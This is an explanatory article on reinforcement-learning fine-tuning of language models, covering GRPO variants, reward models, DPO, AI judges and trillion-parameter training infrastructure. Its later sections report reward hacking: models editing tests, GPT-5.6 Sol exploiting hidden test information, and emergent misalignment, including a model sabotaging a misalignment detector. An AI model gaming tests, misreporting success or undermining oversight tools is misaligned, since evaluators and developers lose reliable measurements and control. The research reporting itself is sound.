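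(0.5 × 3.098 + (−0.5) × (−3.098)) / 8 = +0.387

and the gradient on B's is −0.387. This leaves out the division by length and the KL term. If the program could adjust the two logits directly, one step of size 1 would put them 0.775 further apart and raise the probability of A from 50% to about 68%.

A real model computes its logits from its weights rather than storing them, so the program backpropagates these gradients to the weights. The same weights also help produce other tokens in other texts, so the update affects those too.

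The calculation made method A more likely without determining whether A is the better method. The one failed A attempt lowered A's probability, but the three successful ones raised it by more. If chance had put two of the three correct answers among the B attempts, the same arithmetic would have favoured B.

Bay and Yearick give a formula for the update from a group in which *k* of *G* attempts are correct. The update is the standard deviation of the group's scores, √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, multiplied by the average log-probability gradient of the correct attempts minus that of the wrong ones. In the example, the average gradient on A's logit is 0.5 for the correct attempts and −0.3 for the wrong ones, since one wrong attempt used A and four used B. The update is therefore 0.484 × 0.8 = 0.387, as before. The formula is exact for pass/fail scores on the first update after sampling.

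### Disputed parts of the formula

GRPO divides by the length of the attempt, divides by the standard deviation and subtracts a KL penalty. Researchers have challenged all three since early 2025. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version without them called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

Liu and colleagues object to the length division because it makes the push on each token depend on the length of the attempt. If two wrong attempts have an advantage of −0.775 and lengths of 500 and 5,000 tokens, each token of the short one gets a push of −0.00155 and each token of the long one a push of −0.000155. Longer wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer answers during training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning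 to reason and check its work. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may explain part of the growth. In their experiments, removing both divisions stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer and kept reasoning performance about the same. They also found the length division in popular PPO software that predated GRPO, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, instead averages over all the tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight regardless of which attempt it belongs to. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, this reduces the bias but does not fully remove it, because the divisor still depends on how long the attempts were. Liu and colleagues' version divides by a constant, for which Hugging Face recommends the maximum allowed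 length. Some division helps keep the numbers manageable. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing length from the denominator makes the loss about 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, although an optimizer such as Adam would cancel most of a uniform change of scale.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task influences the weights. By Bay and Yearick's formula, if the contrast between right and wrong attempts is the same, a group of eight with seven correct attempts produces an update 66% as large as that of an evenly split group. Without the division, it would be 44% as large. The division therefore narrows the gap, but the evenly split task still has more influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes instead that the advantage formula gives most weight to nearly decided tasks and very little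 to contested ones. That is true of the single odd attempt but not of the group as a whole. When seven of eight attempts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.331, so the wrong attempt has an advantage of −2.65, while every advantage in an evenly split group is +1 or −1.

The division also changes what the training maximises. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate *p*, whereas GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p*. That curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so a small improvement on a task the model solves 5% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on a task it solves half the time. Whether this is a flaw depends on the goal. In a simulation of 6,000 tasks, with one adjustable number per task, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. In a language model, tasks share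 weights and interfere with each other, so the result may not carry over. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) deliberately amplifies the advantages on hard tasks, moving further from Liu and colleagues' position. Hugging Face's library offers a compromise that takes the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the whole batch.

The KL penalty has had the least support. *DeepSeekMath* estimated it for each token as

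*q* − log *q* − 1,

where *q* is the frozen copy's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The penalty is zero when the two agree. If the frozen copy gives a token 50% and the current model 25%, it is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty was useful when a learned reward model gave the scores, because such a model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. A program that checks the final answer doesn't have this weakness. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the frozen copy. Hugging Face now turns it off by default, and Inclusion AI set its coefficient to zero for Ring-1T. Ring-1T's last stage used human preferences rather than answer checking and also had no KL penalty, so Liu and colleagues' argument can't be the whole explanation for its disappearance.

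| Recipe | Division by length | Division by standard deviation | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | By each attempt's length | Yes | Coefficient of 0.04 |
| *DAPO* | By the group's total tokens | Yes | None |
| Liu and colleagues | By a constant | No | None |
| Microsoft AI | By the batch's total tokens | Yes | None |

Ring-1T kept the division by each attempt's length, so the two trillion-parameter recipes disagree on this point.

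Developers have also changed the clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the push stops, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. *DAPO* argues that this holds back unusual choices and that the model's attempts soon become nearly identical. It raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the original probability and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Microsoft adjusts the upper limit automatically during training, starting at 2.5 times the original probability and going as high as 5 times when the model's choices become too predictable. SAPO, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the sharp cut-off with a push that fades gradually as the ratio moves away from 1.

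*DAPO* measured the cumulative effect of its changes on a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition was 30% with plain GRPO. It rose to 36% when the program ignored attempts that ran out of space, then to 38% with the higher clipping limit, 41% with a gradual penalty for overlong answers and 42% with the new averaging. Finally, removing groups whose attempts were all correct or all wrong raised it to 50%. The developers added the changes in only one order, so the individual gains might have been different in another order.

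### Groups that all pass or all fail

If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The program has then used a lot of computation on attempts that don't change the weights. This happens because the group's own mean is the baseline. A value model that had predicted a 50% chance of success would still produce positive advantages for eight correct attempts.

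For a task with success rate *p*, the chance that all *G* attempts get the same score is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With groups of eight, this happens about 2% of the time at a success rate of 37.5% and 66% of the time at 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of the problems would give no update with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. The model had failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 7.2%.

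*DAPO* discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this improved performance on the hardest tasks fastest but took 3.5 times as many attempts. Microsoft tries to avoid some of those extra attempts by sampling 16 first and continuing to 128 only if between 5% and 80% are correct. It then drops any group whose final success rate is below 10% or above 80%.

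Filtering can't help with a problem that the model never solves. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no signal to improve on without at least one correct attempt. Before tuning, they therefore checked how often several base models could solve a problem at least once in eight attempts, and found that all of them had some success. Pretraining and worked examples have to get the model to solve a problem occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve on it.

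A group whose attempts are all correct or all wrong can still produce an update if the scores include something besides correctness. Microsoft, for example, subtracted a small length penalty during most of its training. If eight correct attempts had different scores between 0.98 and 1.00, dividing by their tiny standard deviation would make their advantages about as large as those in a group split evenly between right and wrong. Microsoft's 80% limit excludes all-correct groups like this one.

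### One score for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. In the eight-attempt example, each token of a correct solution gets +1.291, including arithmetic slips the model later corrected, unnecessary steps and quirks of wording. Each token of the failed A attempt gets −0.775, including the sensible choice of method and every correct step before the mistake. Ring-1T's attempts could be up to 65,536 tokens long.

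Suppose the model also began half of its attempts by restating the question, which had no effect on whether its answer was correct. By chance, two of the four attempts with a restatement were correct, compared with one of the four without. The advantages add up to +1.033 for the attempts with a restatement and −1.033 for those without. The step that raised the probability of method A to 68% would also raise the probability of restating the question from 50% to about 56%.

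Over many groups, such accidents tend to cancel out. If a token has no effect on the score, it appears in good and bad attempts at the same rate, and its average push is zero. A token that lowers the chance of success gets a positive push when the attempt succeeds anyway, but its average push is negative. Uniform credit therefore adds more noise than systematic error. The noise is considerable, though, when each attempt contains thousands of choices and the program samples only a few attempts per task. The cancellation also fails when the formula treats some attempts differently. For example, GRPO divides by length, so padding an answer dilutes the penalty if the answer is wrong. Training can therefore favor padding even when it has no effect on correctness.

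PPO can give credit more precisely by using its value model, which predicts the score at each point in the attempt. One version of the method credits each step with the change in that prediction. For the failed A attempt, a perfect value model might predict 0.375 at the start, 0.75 after the choice of method A, and 0.10 after a mistake. The choice of method gets +0.375, the mistake gets −0.65, and the final score of 0 adds −0.10. These sum to −0.375, the attempt's score minus the original prediction, but most of the blame now falls on the mistake. A setting in PPO moves between this version and one that compares the final score with the prediction at each token. The first depends heavily on the value model's accuracy, and the second is noisier.

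*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step with a separately trained model. The program normalises the step scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −1, their tokens get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −1. The second step's advantage is negative because the third step's low score outweighs its own positive one. This method is more precise than giving the whole attempt a single score, but a step's advantage still depends on the quality of later steps as well as its own.

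*Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a signal based on agreement between the attempts in a group, which doesn't require calls to an outside judge. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised average first-try accuracy by 6.0 points over GRPO, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.6, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. When the model had four tries at each problem, the gain was 2.1 points. Training took nearly the same time as with plain GRPO. The comparison used models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Microsoft's trillion-parameter recipe still uses one advantage for the whole attempt.

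### How much information a score carries

The amount of information in a pass/fail result depends on how predictable the result was. If the success rate is *p*, the average is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

At the 37.5% success rate in the example, this comes to 0.954 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and falls to 0.29 bits at 5%. These figures are upper limits because a checker that sometimes makes mistakes gives less information about whether the answer was right. A score with more than two possible values could carry more information.

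Pretraining text provides much more information per token than the score on an attempt. Microsoft's base model reached 0.244 bits per byte on unfamiliar source code, so a thousand bytes of that code contain about 244 bits that the model hadn't predicted. An attempt at a hard problem may take tens of thousands of tokens, and its score may provide less than one bit. This comparison overstates the difference in usefulness, because many of the bits in text concern incidental details such as variable names, while the score measures something the developer cares about.

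If each of the 3,840 attempts behind a Ring-1T reasoning update gets a pass or a fail, the scores fit in 480 bytes, but the update can change almost any of the model's trillion weights. The scores determine only which attempts the program reinforces and how strongly. The rest of the update comes from the tokens the model wrote and the weights it already had.

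## Where the scores come from and what they fail to distinguish

Developers mainly score attempts with programs that check the answer, reward models trained on human comparisons, and AI judges that follow written criteria. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual names for training on each kind of score: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from human feedback, and from AI feedback. Microsoft AI used all three on its trillion-parameter model.

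### Programs that check the answer

The simplest checker compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For mathematics and science, Microsoft's software extracts the answer from each attempt and checks it against the stored answer using an AI judge or SymPy, an algebra program that can recognise *x*(*x* + 1) and *x*² + *x* as the same expression. Microsoft collected more than 5 million problems for this stage. It rewrote most multiple-choice questions as open questions because a model can often guess the right option, and a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct solution.

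The listed answers can also be wrong. When Microsoft's strongest solver rarely gets the listed answer, an AI judge compares it with the solver's most common answer, with the two shown in random order. If the judge picks the solver's answer, Microsoft drops the problem.

A third of the problems originally asked for proofs. Microsoft turned these into questions with a final answer where it could, because ordinary written proofs are hard to check without a stronger AI judge. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a whole proof written in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a faulty argument fails even if its conclusion is true. It doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the developer intended.

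For programming, the checker runs the model's code on test cases. Microsoft built many of its software tasks from changes that developers proposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the change. To pass, it must make certain failing tests succeed without breaking the tests that already passed. Microsoft started with 4.87 million candidate tasks and kept 265,617 after checking, among other things, that the tests failed with no change to the code and passed with the developers' solution.

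Microsoft combines the task score with two smaller terms:

score = task score + 0.5 × language score − 0.25 × *p* × (length / maximum length)

The language score starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for each non-English word in the model's reasoning, because mixed-language reasoning tended to accompany unstable training. The length penalty rises with *p*, the share of attempts that solve the problem, which leaves room for long reasoning on hard problems. An attempt at half the maximum length loses 0.1 points if the model solves the problem 80% of the time, but only 0.0125 if it solves it 10% of the time.

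### Reward models

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Developers can instead show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, usually an adapted language model that outputs one number per answer, to predict the choices. The standard formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

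P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1.1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.333), or 75%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. With a gap of 1.1, the loss is 0.29 if the person chose A and 1.39 if the person chose B. A choice of A pushes the gap up with strength 0.25, and a choice of B pushes it down with strength 0.75. If three people in four choose A, these pushes cancel out and the gap settles at 1.1.

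Only the gaps between scores matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A gap of 1.1 could mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that three-quarters of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. The formula also can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Microsoft's reward model takes several answers at once and predicts a rating from 1 to 5 for each. An answer's score is the predicted probability of a 5. Ratings for answers later in the list were noisier, so the program runs the model once per answer, rotating the list to put each answer first.

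Training on human preferences can reward the wrong thing even when the reward model predicts those preferences well. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an article for the research newsletter SemiAnalysis, attributes the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to training on user preferences.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adjusts the language model from the comparisons without training a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced it in 2023. They began with the usual goal of raising the expected score while paying a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from a frozen reference model. The best possible model for that goal gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

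*P*_ref(*y*) × e^(*s*(*y*)/β),

where *P*_ref is the reference model's probability and *s* is the score. Rearranging gives

*s*(*y*) = β log(*P*(*y*) / *P*_ref(*y*)) + *c*,

where *c* depends on the request but is the same for every answer to it. When two of these scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, *c* cancels. The gap between a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l* is then

Δ = β [ log(*P*(*w*) / *P*_ref(*w*)) − log(*P*(*l*) / *P*_ref(*l*)) ],

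and the loss is −log(1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))). Every term is a probability that the model computes anyway, so ordinary backpropagation can lower the loss.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6. Then Δ is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, which again gives 75%. Lowering the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 16 would give the same loss, so DPO can make a preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further.

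DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning because developers can prepare all the pairs in advance, and the model doesn't have to write new attempts during training. But the pairs may not contain the mistakes the model currently makes.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers according to a prompt. The prompt often includes a rubric, a list of specific criteria. For instruction-following tasks, Microsoft's judge makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each criterion, and the program averages several runs. Rubrics can bring expert knowledge into the grading. Patel and AJ report that more than 260 physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers. They also report that Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models with fixed rules, judges given a reference answer, and judges given none.

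Developers can change a rubric in minutes, whereas changing a reward model requires collecting new comparisons and retraining it. But judges have their own biases. Microsoft found that rubric-based feedback tended to make answers longer and more heavily styled, so it added a penalty for answers outside the normal length range for the request. It also found that models exploited verifiable scores less than other kinds.

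If the scores were just added up, a dangerous answer could make up for a low safety score by being well written. For some requests, Microsoft therefore gives any unsafe answer the minimum score and never grades its quality. For others, a less important score counts only when all the attempts in a group tie on the more important one.

### The same score for different reasons

A score separates attempts by their results, and the update reinforces whatever produced a good result. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested this with a deliberately simple task. The prompt gives a rule for replacing each 1 or 2 with a pair of digits, and the model must apply it to six digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 112122 becomes 121221122121. A flawed checker compares only the last pair, so an answer with the right format that ends in 21 gets full marks even if the other ten digits are wrong.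 A random answer has a 1 in 4 chance of passing this check, but only a 1 in 4,096 chance of being correct.

Besides letting some wrong answers through, the flaw can train a model to cheat. Suppose a model is equally likely to attempt a coding problem honestly or to exploit a weakness in the tests. In a group of eight attempts, one of the four honest attempts passes, and so do all four exploits. The advantages have the same totals as in the earlier example, with the exploit in place of method A, so the same step would raise the probability of the exploit from 50% to about 68%. The honest success receives as much credit as each exploit, but the three honest failures outweigh it. This bias towards cheating grows as honest attempts succeed less often.

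If every attempt eventually passes by cheating, all the advantages are zero. An occasional honest solution then gets no extra credit, so the scores don't push the model back toward honest solutions.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as a model raising its training score while the true objective gets worse. Patel and AJ use the term more broadly, for any high score that a model gets through a loophole without really doing the task. Hacking is hard to measure because researchers usually don't know the true score of an individual attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used a task with exact scores and compared them with seven flawed checkers. In every replication run with one overly lenient checker, 4-billion-parameter models ended with a lower true score than models trained on exact scores. The difference was statistically significant in most runs. The experiments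 covered only one kind of task and one training recipe.

Microsoft saw three main kinds of reward hacking in its software tasks. The model searched the internet for the published solution, looked for it in the project's stored history, or tampered with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted later history and restored the test files before grading. A model could still alter the testing software, for example by changing how it checks whether two values are equal, so Microsoft also uses language models to look for suspicious attempts. Released models have behaved similarly. Patel and AJ describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing test files to make the tests pass instead of fixing its code.

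### GPT-5.6 Sol

The problem can make even a finished model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

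METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task prohibited. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

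When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the model's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

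The evaluation doesn't establish why GPT-5.6 Sol cheats. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI had the right to review the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The results do show how important it is to recognise cheating. A developer who trained a model on similar tasks and scored it only by the tests would reinforce exploits along with real solutions.

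Penalising detected cheating helps only partly, since an honest attempt and an undetected cheat still get the same score. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see, and would worry more about a later model that appeared much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, in an experiment that *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. They trained GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.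 The training used example answers rather than scores, so it worked like pretraining on a small, specialised text.

Other bad training examples have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, with eight answers to each of 168 prompts from outside the training subject. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

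Low misalignment rates are harder to interpret than high ones. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, trained models on examples of unusual but harmless preferences. An AI judge still classed 5.9% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. The critique compares these rates with a reported 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of 4% or 5% may therefore reflect a general disturbance from training or judging errors, although neither seems likely to explain rates around 30%.

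OpenAI researchers found that scores can produce the effect too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tuned o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a judge that rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance. Misalignment on unrelated questions grew as training continued and was stronger in a version without safety training. Because a score carries so little information, the researchers suggest that the training draws on something already present in the model.

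The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Imitating such a character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens the character, along with the rest of its behaviour. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they called a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. Some of the tuned o3-mini models also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

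*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions in four openly released models. Changing a single direction produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched for web documents related to these directions and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the explanation, though several of the directions concern sarcasm or jailbreaks rather than one evil character.

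### From cheating to sabotage

Rewarding bad advice on purpose is artificial, but reward hacking can happen by accident. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study that tested whether reward hacking has the same effect. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then tuned it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with fictional criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

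Since then, other groups have tried to reproduce the result on open models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so cheating was often the only way to pass. The prompt mentioned two tricks, ending the program before the tests ran and storing the expected answers in the code. Models that learned these tricks used them in nearly every attempt by the end of training, which took at most 24 steps. Their cheating and misalignment rose at about the same time. The misalignment tests included chances to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The five runs had combined scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no similar rise in misalignment.

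The UK AI Security Institute got weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tuned two families of open models with up to 120 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises their findings as consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment across models and runs. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but they did see more deception and sabotage of oversight.

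Reward hacking can therefore lead to wider misconduct, but it doesn't always. Researchers also usually encourage the cheating with hints or examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that earlier studies leave open whether reinforcement learning creates the tendency to cheat or strengthens one that earlier training produced.

### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is a better checker. Jose and Stastny repeated their training with the loopholes closed, and the resulting models were less misaligned than the ones that had learned to cheat. But developers can close only the loopholes they know about.

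Another remedy is more training on good examples. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on the same amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, reduced the share to 0.5%.

These figures come from ordinary test questions, and Dubiński and colleagues found that such questions can miss the problem. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations during training, then asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. That instruction made the prompts resemble the insecure training examples.

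| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, code-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations remained misaligned on code-like prompts. Similarly, after standard training on human preferences, an Anthropic model behaved well in chat but not in programming. More varied safety training did work, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

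A less obvious remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to change the instructions during training so that they allow cheating. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer violates its instructions. In Anthropic's study, this greatly reduced the wider misalignment, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. Anthropic says it uses the method when training Claude. Jose and Stastny also found that inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

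The method has limits. Golechha and colleagues saw the highest average misalignment with a prompt that asked the model to cheat, though the rates were mostly low and the uncertainty was large. Anthropic reports that repeating the training data more times sometimes made the method less effective. In experiments with example answers, Dubiński and colleagues found that the permission itself could later trigger misalignment, as could similar prompts with the opposite meaning. This triggering effect was smaller, but still present, when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

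Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating more kindly. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. Its earlier stated opinions did not predict how tuning would change its behaviour.

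## Running the comparison on a trillion parameters

Developers usually split each training step for a very large model between two programs. An inference engine generates the attempts, and a training engine computes the gradients and updates the weights. Each program has its own copy of the model because the two jobs call for different software. The inference engine has to generate thousands of attempts at once, one token at a time, as fast as possible. The training engine processes whole, finished attempts and has to store activations for the backward pass.

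### One step through the machines

*Every Step Evolves* gives enough detail to follow a step in Ring-1T's reasoning stage:

1. The inference engine writes eight attempts at each of 480 tasks, or about 252 million tokens if every attempt reaches the 65,536-token limit.
2. Checkers score the attempts. To run the model's code, the system can start an isolated environment in about a tenth of a second.
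3. The training engine runs the attempts through its own copy of the model, backpropagates from the advantages and updates the weights with AdamW. The step size is 0.000002, a hundredth of the peak that Microsoft used in pretraining.
4. The system copies the new weights to the inference engine in under ten seconds. Older systems needed minutes, or tens of minutes if they passed the weights through shared files.

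The later stage, which used human preferences, was smaller, with 80 questions per step and attempts of up to 32,768 tokens.

All this runs on GPUs, the processors used to train language models. Ring-1T's developers mention thousands of them without giving an exact number. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used 320 Nvidia H200 GPUs to tune another trillion-parameter model. Jiang (2026), in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, calculates that tuning every weight of Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's 1.04-trillion-parameter model, takes at least 288 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even with texts of only about 4,000 tokens. Of these, 256 are for training and 32 are for generating the model's attempts.

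### Two engines, two probabilities

The two engines hold the same weights but compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would leave 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 100 would give 101. The engines divide the work among processors differently, so they add in different orders. The exponentials in the softmax function then magnify any error in a token's score. An error of 0.1 changes the token's odds by about 10%.

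A mixture of experts can turn a tiny difference into a large one. In an example from Jiang, the inference engine gives expert 7 a score of 0.501 and expert 9 a score of 0.499, so it picks expert 7. The training engine gets 0.498 and 0.502 and picks expert 9. From then on, the two engines are calculating with different weights.

This matters because the gradient formula assumes that the attempts came from the model being updated. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that expert choices also make this error hard to separate from the error caused by making several updates from one batch.

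The mismatch can grow until training fails. In a 16.8-billion-parameter model from the Ring family, the average score under ordinary GRPO collapsed after 180 to 200 steps. On Ring-1T, the size of the gradient and the mismatch between the engines both rose rapidly under GRPO.

*Every Step Evolves* also offers a theorem about this growth. If δ is the disagreement at one step, measured as a KL divergence, then at the next step it is at least

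(1 + ½ημ) δ,

where μ is the step size and η is a positive constant. Growth of 1% per step, for example, would double the disagreement in 70 steps. However, the proof assumes that the error in the gradient pushes the engines further apart, and the result holds only once the disagreement has passed a threshold. The theorem therefore describes how the problem compounds if the error has this effect, without establishing that it does. The observed collapses are better evidence.

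### IcePop

Ring-1T's developers dealt with the mismatch by checking every token and ignoring those on which the engines disagreed too much. Their method, IcePop, computes the ratio

*k* = training engine's probability / inference engine's probability,

using the weights that wrote the attempt for both. It then multiplies the token's part of the GRPO objective by

M(*k*) = *k* if 0.5 ≤ *k* ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise.

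Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.20. If the training engine gives it 0.15, the ratio is 0.75 and the token counts three-quarters as much as usual. This corrects for the inference engine choosing the token more often than the training engine would. If the training engine gives it 0.05, the ratio is 0.25 and the token has no influence on the update.

On the 16.8-billion-parameter model, IcePop excluded one or two tokens in every thousand. The model tended to be less certain what to write at these tokens, so the method sometimes discards real choices along with numerical noise. It still did better than TIS, an earlier correction that reduces the influence of such tokens without removing them. On Ring-1T, IcePop kept the gradient and the disagreement under control.

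The developers had to find the limits by experiment. Training remained stable when they widened the range to between 0.4 and 5, but became unstable immediately when they narrowed it to between 0.5 and 2, even though a narrower range excludes more of the tokens on which the engines disagree. *Every Step Evolves* doesn't explain why, and it acknowledges that the remaining numerical differences could still cause instability.

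Tang and colleagues, some of whom work at Ant Group and also contributed to Ring-1T, later tested IcePop on a 104-billion-parameter model. Training collapsed within about 800 steps without a correction and lasted until about step 2,700 with IcePop, but it stayed stable with their own method. Their method uses a single ratio, the training engine's current probability for a token divided by the inference engine's original one, and caps it at 5. Tokens above the cap still contribute. The software also computes the attention weights and final token scores at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit. Their update rule gives unlikely tokens more influence than Ring-1T's does, which magnifies mismatches, so the test may have been unusually hard on IcePop.

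### Which experts learn from a token

For each token, a mixture-of-experts layer outputs a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. An expert that the router didn't choose is missing from the sum, so a small change to its weights has no effect on the loss, and it gets no gradient from that token. Ring-1T's router chooses 8 of 256 experts per token, so each expert would learn from about 3% of the tokens if the router spread them evenly.

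When the choice of expert flips, the training engine therefore adjusts the wrong one. In Jiang's example, it would adjust expert 9, although expert 7 helped produce the token.

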